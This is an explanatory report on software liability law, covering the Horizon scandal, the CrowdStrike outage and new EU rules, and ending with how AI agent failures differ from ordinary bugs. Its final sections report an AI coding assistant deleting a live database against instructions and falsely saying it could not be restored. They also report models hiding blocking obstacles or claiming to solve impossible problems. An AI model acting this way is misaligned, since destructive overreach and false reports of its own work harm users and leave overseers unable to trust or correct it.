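Musser considers the size of the possible losses the most serious problem. Every copy of a program has the same bugs, so all of the supplier's customers can suffer losses at the same time. Insurers can cover car accidents because the accidents happen separately and in fairly predictable numbers. They find it much harder to cover a loss that may hit thousands of businesses in one day, as the NotPetya attack did in 2017. Hackers backed by Russia hid malicious code in an update to a Ukrainian company's accounting software and caused about $10 billion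 in damage.

### The case against it

Critics reply that suppliers have little reason to fix faults when other people pay for the consequences. Lawyers often argue that the law should put a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, and Kaner thought that for mass-market software this was usually the supplier. Suppose a bug costs 100,000 customers $5 each in lost work, or $500,000 in total. The supplier could fix it for $50,000, but expects to spend only $20,000 on complaints and refunds if it doesn't. It therefore saves $30,000 by leaving the bug in, even though the fix would save ten times its cost.

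Kaner points out that companies' usual measure of the cost of poor quality included support calls, refunds and lost sales, but not customers' losses. He thought developers too often made small savings that they knew would cost customers far more.

Freedom of contract also poorly describes how most people get software. A person buying one copy of a Microsoft program cannot negotiate the licence. Musser adds that even a large company usually can't inspect the source code, so it has no good way to judge the risk it is accepting.

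The arguments for protecting suppliers are strongest for faults nobody has found, since no supplier can promise to find them all, and much weaker for faults the supplier already knows about. Timberline could have told Mortenson about the four conditions simply by sending a letter, and a duty to do so would not have threatened innovation or made the company uninsurable.

### Reform proposals, 2020 to 2023

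The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has penalised some companies for poor security, but these actions don't compensate the people who were harmed.

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2019 to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks. Its 2020 report proposed making suppliers liable when attackers exploit a vulnerability that the supplier knew about and had not fixed. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone steal, alter or block access to data. Under the commission's draft bill, which Musser describes, a supplier would meet its duty by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning about the vulnerability. If it failed to, victims could recover for injuries, property damage and economic losses above $75,000, up to 15 per cent of the supplier's annual revenue.

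That limit would have protected suppliers less than it seems to, because it appears to apply to each lawsuit separately. SolarWinds, whose software hackers compromised in 2020, counted 425 of the 500 largest American companies among its customers. If all 425 sued and each recovered the maximum, 15 per cent of SolarWinds' annual revenue, the company would owe almost 64 times that revenue.

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy also called for a software liability law. It said markets often reward companies for selling vulnerable products, and proposed a safe harbour, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed approved practices. When Musser's article appeared in November 2025, Congress had not passed such a law and the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in one.

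Musser objects that these proposals deal only with security. Under them, a company that crashed its customers' computers with an untested update would not be liable. The supplier whose software was used to spread NotPetya might have been, though it could hardly have stopped a state's hackers. A supplier close to the 90-day deadline would also have a strong reason to rush out a patch, even if the patch harmed its customers more than the vulnerability was likely to. Adams found that many of IBM's failures came from attempted repairs, which suggests that this danger is realistic.

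### Products or professionals

Reformers disagree about what a court should examine. The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky want the law to treat software as a product and to stop enforcing licences that waive liability. A court would then ask whether the supplier could reasonably have designed the program without the flaw. They argue that this makes suppliers responsible for how safe the program is, even if their paperwork is in order. Jim Dempsey would combine a similar test with automatic liability for certain bad practices and a safe harbour for developers who follow good ones. Several reformers cite a built-in password that the customer cannot change as an example of a bad practice.

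Musser thinks the product test addresses the wrong question. Once someone has found a bug, it is usually easy to show that the program would have been better without it. It is harder to decide how much effort the developer should have made to find it, and the answer depends on how the developer worked.

Musser therefore proposes treating software development as a profession, like medicine or law. A surgeon promises careful treatment, not a cure, and patients can't judge the work. So the law gives professionals a duty of care that doesn't depend on the contract and lets clients recover purely financial losses, and courts are skeptical of disclaimers. Musser argues that software users are in the same position. Expert witnesses would tell the court what a competent developer would have done, which is similar to the process evidence that aviation authorities accept.

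The duty would extend only to customers and a few others who the developer knew would rely on the work. Volunteers who give software away would owe no duty to strangers, and a supplier would not have to pay everyone further down the supply chain. Under this rule, a court could have asked whether a competent developer who knew about the bug in May would have sold Mortenson the program in July without a warning.

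People with no contract would remain unprotected. If hackers stole customer records from a shop, the shop could sue its software supplier, but the shop's customers could not. Musser accepts this to limit liability, and admits that a supplier with millions of direct customers could still be ruined.

Malpractice law also needs a profession with agreed standards. In 1997 Kaner doubted that software had one. For example, he regarded detailed written test scripts as one of the industry's worst practices, and knew that many of his readers would disagree. Musser notes that specialists have since published many guides to secure programming, which give a court more guidance on security flaws than on ordinary bugs. Programmers still don't need a licence, and most are employees, whereas malpractice law usually applies to individuals. Musser presents malpractice as an imperfect fit but a better starting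 point than product liability.

### What the liability rules relied on

The economic loss rule and the disclaimers did not depend on any of the four properties. A court could apply them without asking what had gone wrong inside the program or whether anyone could repeat, trace or repair the fault. Both protect the seller of a statistical model as readily as the seller of a payroll program.

Claims for physical injury depended most on tracing the failure to a cause. Singh's lawyers could point to Layout 6, while the parents in South Carolina could not prove what had silenced the alarm. The ability to reproduce a failure also helped, as when Timberline's programmer confirmed how to produce the error message, but a jury did not always need it.

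The reform proposals assumed that a bug, once fixed, stays fixed. The Solarium Commission's 90-day rule makes sense only if a supplier can release a patch that removes the vulnerability, and the product test compares the program with a corrected version of itself. Malpractice depends less on such assumptions, because a court can judge how carefully developers worked without identifying the line that failed. The customer must still show that carelessness caused the loss. All of these rules could apply to a program that changed after the sale, but a customer whose supplier kept updating it would need a record of which version was running when the loss occurred.

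## Horizon, CrowdStrike and the new European rules, 1999 to 2026

American customers who sued over a bug had to show that the software was at fault. Defendants in English criminal courts had much the same task when the evidence against them came from a computer, and they could go to prison if convicted.

### The Post Office's missing money

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a Fujitsu company, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, counted their cash and compared it with Horizon's total. If the cash was short, the Post Office usually made them pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

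Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). The rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. The Post Office acted on the assumption that Horizon was exposing thefts that earlier accounts had hidden. The other possible explanation was that Horizon was reporting shortfalls that did not exist.

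Fujitsu's engineers had evidence for the second. They kept a log of known errors, as large suppliers normally do. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop the counters in a branch from sharing their records, so a transfer might enter the accounts twice. A Fujitsu engineer noted in 2006 that the problem had been around for years and affected some branches most weeks. In 2010 engineers found another fault, which made a discrepancy disappear from the branch's screen but stay in the Post Office's central records if staff took certain steps while closing their accounts.

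Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss the 2010 fault and recorded in their notes that it could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. In October 2010 Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial accused of stealing £74,000. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be wrong, but the jury never heard about the 2010 fault. It convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

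Like much other software, Horizon ran with known faults. A telephone company could let its software drop an occasional call because the caller lost little and dialled again. But a subpostmaster could lose her savings or her freedom because of an error in Horizon, and the people who knew about the faults did not tell the court.

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. According to Computer Weekly, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that courts instead presume that a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence that it had not. Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. The repeal restored an older presumption that judges had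 developed for machines such as traffic lights.

The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a defendant who blamed the computer first had to produce some evidence that it had gone wrong, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all of that evidence.

The Law Commission had reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on incorrect conclusions. The criticism is fair, because the Pentium flaw had shown in 1994 that a wrong answer can look just like a right one, and Horizon's false totals looked like correct ones.

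Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. A Post Office employee who knew nothing of Fujitsu's error log could have vouched for Horizon in the same way. Disclosing the log would have helped defendants much more than section 69.

### The 2019 judgment and the stalled reform

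A group of 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office in the civil courts, where their experts could examine Fujitsu's records. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Bugs had caused false shortfalls, and Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. A few days before the judgment, the Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million.

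The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the others at once in May 2024 with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act did not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and its reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

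The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on the presumption. BCS, the professional body for computing, replied that it was "increasingly unfit", Computer Weekly reported. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who had called for reform for years, wanted a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would update regularly. Fraser has warned that there is no simple replacement. If prosecutors had to prove that the software behind every text message and breath test was sound, trials would become slower and more expensive without becoming much fairer. A narrower rule could require whoever runs a system to hand over its error log when a case depends on its figures.

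The government appears not to have published its decision by early December 2026, so the presumption still stands.

### The CrowdStrike update

The Post Office denied for years that its Horizon system had faults. CrowdStrike, an American security company, admitted a fault in its own software within hours, but the fault had already stopped millions of computers.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. To keep up with attackers, the company frequently sent out small files of new detection rules, which Falcon read without any change to the program itself. On 19 July 2024 one of these files made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's own investigation traced the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

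1. In February 2024 the company introduced a kind of rule with 21 fields, each to be compared with a value from the computer. The part of Falcon that collected the values supplied only 20.
2. The first rules of this kind accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
3. A rule in the July file did specify something for the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value that was not there and reached into memory it should not have used. Because Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows stopped too.

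CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they also accepted anything in the 21st field. A separate program checked each new file before release, but it was written as if Falcon would receive 21 values, so it passed the file. A test in which the 21st field alone changed the outcome would have exposed the fault, and aviation's level A rules require tests of that kind.

The company sent the file to all its customers at once. Many of them deliberately ran an older version of Falcon in case a new one had problems, but that choice did not apply to the rule files. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file from them one at a time.

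Spare computers did not help if they also ran Falcon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several supposedly independent systems fail at once for the same reason. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it.

### Delta's suit

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Its contract with CrowdStrike limited damages to "single-digit millions" of dollars, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Delta could therefore recover at most about 2 per cent of its losses unless CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or had committed wilful misconduct. Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on the state of the airline's computer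 systems, pointing out that American and United were flying normally much sooner.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike go ahead, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe held that this was enough to state a claim for gross negligence, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. At that stage a judge reads the allegations generously and does not decide whether they are true. Ellerbe dismissed part of the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

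This appears to be the latest ruling, and it does not settle whether the cap on damages holds. CrowdStrike's lawyers maintain that both the contract and Georgia law cap the damages, and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* interpreted the ruling as supporting that position. The cap could become irrelevant if CrowdStrike is found grossly negligent, but Delta would bear nearly all of its loss if the finding is only ordinary carelessness.

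Others have had less success. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by air passengers (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The lower court had found that their claims conflicted with federal airline law. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer refused to pay, arguing that third parties had already compensated the airline in full.

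### Software as a product in European law

In October 2024 the European Union replaced its 1985 product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The same rule applies to a program on a disk, an app and a service that runs on the supplier's computers, so the American argument over goods and services doesn't arise. Volunteers who give away free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its own product is liable for defects in it.

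A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A program that is merely slow or inconvenient is not defective in this sense. Releasing a better version, such as one that fixes a bug, does not prove that the old one was defective.

Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence for software the manufacturer still controls, which includes any product it can still update. The manufacturer is liable if it releases an update that creates a danger or fails to supply one needed for safety. If the owner negligently ignores an update, a court can reduce the compensation. A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody, rather than just the manufacturer itself, could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge at the time. Member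 states may drop this defence, and Finland's draft law does, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

The rules on evidence differ most from the ones the subpostmasters faced. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. The court must then presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

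- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The European Union cites machine learning as an example of such complexity and says claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

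### Which losses count

A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability, so a licence like Timberline's would not protect a manufacturer. But only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the property is used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss by itself, so it excludes roughly the same losses as the American economic loss rule.

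Suppose a faulty update to a heating controller lets a house freeze, and a pipe bursts. The owner could claim for the flooded floor but not for the controller itself. If the water destroyed a computer holding family photographs, the owner could also claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup existed. Several losses described earlier would have come out like this if they had fallen under the directive:

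| Loss | Could the person or company claim? |
|---|---|
| Paramjit Singh's burned heart | Yes, as personal injury |
| Mortenson's low bid | No, as a company's financial loss |
| A subpostmaster's payments for a false shortfall | No, as a purely financial loss |
| Delta's cancelled flights | No, as a company's financial loss |

The directive will therefore help people when software injures them or damages their homes or private files. In the United States, people injured by software could often already sue. The directive does not cover the largest losses from ordinary bugs, although claimants can still use other national laws, such as contract law.

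### National laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, so at least four of the 27 states had passed laws before the deadline.

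The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to earlier programs. If a state misses the deadline, anyone suing a company there would generally have to rely on existing national law until the new law takes effect.

### A duty to report and repair

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, requires manufacturers to deal with security vulnerabilities before anyone is harmed, whereas liability law applies afterwards. The Act covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks, including baby monitors. As a regulation, it takes effect without national legislation.

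The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month.

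From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not release a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The product liability directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, so the two laws complement each other. But the Act requires repairs only for security flaws. Timberline's bug, for example, gave attackers no way in, so the Act would not have required a repair.

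### Objections from industry

Business groups have concentrated on the new rules of evidence. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) urged lawmakers to preserve procedural fairness and singled out the disclosure provisions. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants official guidance on when courts should presume a defect. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that business leaders at a March 2026 meeting in Brussels also warned that differing national laws would fragment the single market and increase litigation.

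The directive addresses some of these concerns. Courts may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure and can keep trade secrets confidential, and a manufacturer can demand evidence from the claimant in return. The worry about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. For a product built on machine learning, a claimant might nearly always face "excessive difficulties", and the case would then depend on what a judge considers likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted even less demanding wording, which may conflict with the directive.

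The reporting deadlines may be hard to meet because many manufacturers lack an accurate list of the software in their products, according to Doc McConnell of Finite State, a company that sells compliance tools. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes McConnell as saying that the hard part is finding out within hours whether a product is vulnerable and who is affected. McConnell has a commercial interest in saying so, but a company that cannot answer those questions also cannot warn its customers, which is a reason to require reporting.

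Companies also argue that liability discourages innovation. In October 2026, as members of the European Parliament argued over new AI liability rules after the European Commission had withdrawn an earlier proposal, a Green member replied, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison works for products that obviously malfunction. It is weaker for a program that works well for almost everyone and fails in a rare case that no test would have found. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must still pay for that failure unless it can prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

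### What changed and what did not

European consumers gained the most, because suppliers can no longer use a licence to avoid paying for injuries, damaged property or lost private data. Suppliers also remain responsible for a program for as long as they can update it. Businesses that lose money to a bug still depend on their contracts for compensation, in both Europe and the United States. English courts still presume that a computer was working properly.

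That presumption relied on none of the four properties, because a court could apply it without knowing anything about the program. To rebut it, defendants had to trace a shortfall to a fault, and only Fujitsu had the records to do that. The European presumptions help claimants who cannot trace a failure, and they apply even if the running version differs from the one the manufacturer first sold. The Cyber Resilience Act does depend on lasting repairs, since a duty to fix vulnerabilities achieves little if they come back.

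CrowdStrike's engineers could reproduce the crash, trace its cause and fix it permanently. A new rules file had made Falcon follow an untested code path, although Falcon's own code had not changed that morning.

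## How the failures of AI agents differ from ordinary bugs

CrowdStrike's engineers could reproduce the crash, but an engineer investigating an agent's mistake may repeat the customer's request word for word and see the agent handle it correctly. An agent combines an ordinary program with a language model, and the two parts have the four properties to different degrees.

### Why the same question gets different answers

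A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it calculates how likely each possible token is, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random, favouring the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

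Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which one large model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

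The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order varies because a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. Many engineers had thought the cause was that processors working in parallel finish at unpredictable times. Because batch size depends on demand, the probabilities shift slightly with the number of other people using the service. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can change which one is more likely, and the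 rest of the answer depends on which token is chosen.

The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same results. But a single customer can't repeat a result because other customers' requests are part of the input. The cash machine fault was similar because neither customer could see what the other was doing.

Engineers can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, and in a separate test they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same method into SGLang, a program for running language models. For an agent, this solves only part of the problem, because a web search may return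 different pages tomorrow. To replay an agent's run exactly, an engineer also needs a record of everything its tools returned.

Getting the same output from the same request would also help only if people always worded their requests the same way. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded questions, including a set of school mathematics problems. Of the problems the median model had originally solved, it failed 18 per cent in at least one other wording, and the figure ranged from 8 to 82 per cent across models. Of the problems the median model had originally failed, it solved 64 per cent in at least one other wording. A deterministic model can have the same weakness, since every wording is a new input. Nobody can read a model and list the wordings that will make it fail, the way an engineer could read the Zune's code and list the days on which it would freeze.

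### Five runs of the same task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how consistently agents behave. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, an agent works in an airline's customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other people had found errors in the remaining 24. The second set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code.

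Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each request, with the typos and abbreviations that real customers use. They changed the format of dates and field names, and made tools fail with timeouts and error messages. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used another language model to check for broken rules.

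A plain success rate can hide how an agent fails. Suppose two agents each complete 60 per cent of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same tasks and always fails at the others, so its users can learn which jobs not to give it. The other has a 60 per cent chance at every task, so experience teaches its users nothing about which jobs to avoid. Rabanser and colleagues separate such cases with a score for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

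consistency = (2p − 1)²

They average the score over all tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the unpredictable one 0.04. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64. If its runs are independent, the chance that five in a row succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent:

| Success rate on a task | Consistency | Chance that five runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
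| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% |

Estimating an agent's success rate, p, from only five runs makes the agent look steadier than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent would score 0.71 on average.

AI agents' accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to reach a solution.

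Some models did much worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded the question, but broken tools caused little trouble. The result for broken tools is weaker than it looks, because few calls were likely to fail completely. The researchers triggered a fault in 20 per cent of tool calls, but their published procedure retries the call up to three times before returning an error. Given the probabilities in that procedure, only about 2 per cent of calls would end in an error.

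The larger improvements were that recent models broke fewer rules and that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. The most common violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. On GAIA, however, models did not get noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A model that reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

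Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they tried only one set of supporting software with each, and that a language model judged the violations. Agents may also be less consistent in normal use, where sampling temperatures are higher. They also respond to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They argue that this is true only of a model that never fails, and that equally accurate models that do fail can fail in very different ways.

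### Newer models and easy questions

The study includes no model released after May 2026. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested several newer ones as agents that answer questions about changes in land from four decades of satellite images. Each model answered the same 226 questions three times:

| Model | Right every time | Right once or twice | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
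| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 0.95 for consistency under the Princeton formula and GPT-6 Luna about 0.61, though three runs overstate consistency even more than five do. The best new models were quite consistent on this task. Three of the top five got more questions wrong in every run than in only some runs. These repeated failures resemble Gray's Bohrbugs, which are repeatable faults.

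AI models are somewhat inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for the same five fell to 86 per cent. The best score was 92.4 per cent, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

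These results exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Mistakes in reading images made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The exam also tests models rather than agents, because the researchers left out tools and multi-step tasks so that the scores would reflect the model alone. An agent has more opportunities to go wrong, but it can also check its work.

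### Where hallucinations come from

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer. An engineer may find in its log that it made up an order number, but the available explanations for why the model did so are statistical.

Kalai and colleagues relate hallucination to the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. A program that produced only true statements could also do the sorting, by rejecting any statement it would never produce. Producing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. If nothing in a model's training lets it distinguish true statements on some subject from plausible false ones, it will sometimes produce the false ones.

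Language models are more prone to hallucinate some facts than others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model whose probabilities match its training text well must hallucinate arbitrary facts at a certain rate, however good the text is. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody could work out from other information, such as a stranger's birthday. The problem mainly concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of well-known books, or systematic ones, such as arithmetic.

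Companies train models further after this stage, which could teach them to express uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how the main tests are scored, which they think would do more good than adding new tests for hallucination.

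This account explains why models hallucinate and which subjects are most at risk, but it does not identify a specific defect for an engineer to fix. The Zune failed because its programmer left out a case that the loop needed, whereas a model that invents a birthday may be doing what its training rewarded.

### Bugs in the code around the model

Many agent failures have more familiar causes. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 public software projects for building or running agents, and sorted them into 34 types. The most common cause, at 28 per cent, was data in the wrong form, such as when a program needs a number but receives a sentence from the model. Another 21.9 per cent came from changes in other software that the agent depended on. Some faults could have occurred in any program, including wrong times caused by faulty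 date conversions and failed logins caused by expired credentials.

Programmers can usually trace such faults and fix them permanently, for instance by checking the format of the model's output before using it. But Shah and colleagues found that poor error handling and sparse logs often made simple mistakes hard to diagnose.

The sample can't show what share of all agent failures comes from ordinary code. Shah and colleagues used only issues that developers had closed and changes they had accepted, and removed reports that nobody could reproduce. That selection favours faults in code and leaves out many that begin in the model. In a survey of 145 developers, most said the list covered the faults they had met, but some wanted it to include mistakes of meaning and coordination failures between agents.

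### Failures that look like success

Engineers can trace a failure only if someone notices it. A conventional program that can't find a file usually stops or displays an error, because its programmer wrote a check for that case. Even Timberline's faulty program displayed error messages. An agent writes its own report of its work, and the report can be just as convincing when the work has failed, a problem engineers call silent failure.

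In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. According to Jason Lemkin, the investor using it, the assistant then reported that the data could not be restored, but he restored it with Replit's own rollback feature. The deletion was hard to miss, but if Lemkin had believed the false statement about recovery, he could have lost the data permanently. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that testing the assistant with different wordings of the ban on deletion would have shown whether it followed the ban.

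The problem persists in more capable models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

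An agent may leave an obstacle out of its report even if the model has detected it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) found that a model can recognize that a problem has no solution and still claim to have solved it. A user who reads only the final report would not learn that the problem was impossible.

### Repairs with no line to correct

When the fault lies in the model, engineers can change its instructions, train it further or add a check in the surrounding code. Instructions often help without removing the fault. Those OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the unreported obstacles but did not eliminate them. Replit's assistant deleted the database despite an instruction not to. Further training changes the learned numbers that the model uses for every task, so fixing one behaviour can alter others. A check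 in ordinary code lasts longer. If the refund program rejects any order number that isn't in the shop's records, it will reject an invented one however the model produced it.

Confirming that a repair has worked is also harder. If an agent made a mistake in one run out of ten, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single regression test even if the repair did nothing. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting a required success rate, such as 95 per cent of runs. For just one wording of one request, engineers would need 59 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent now fails less than one time in 20, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent.

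### Whether the tested version is the one that runs

Many buyers use a model that runs on its supplier's computers, where the supplier can replace it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can make an agent more or less reliable in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Buyers who run their own copy can keep the model fixed, but they have to keep the hardware fixed too, because the same calculation can give different results on different hardware, as Thinking Machines Lab notes.

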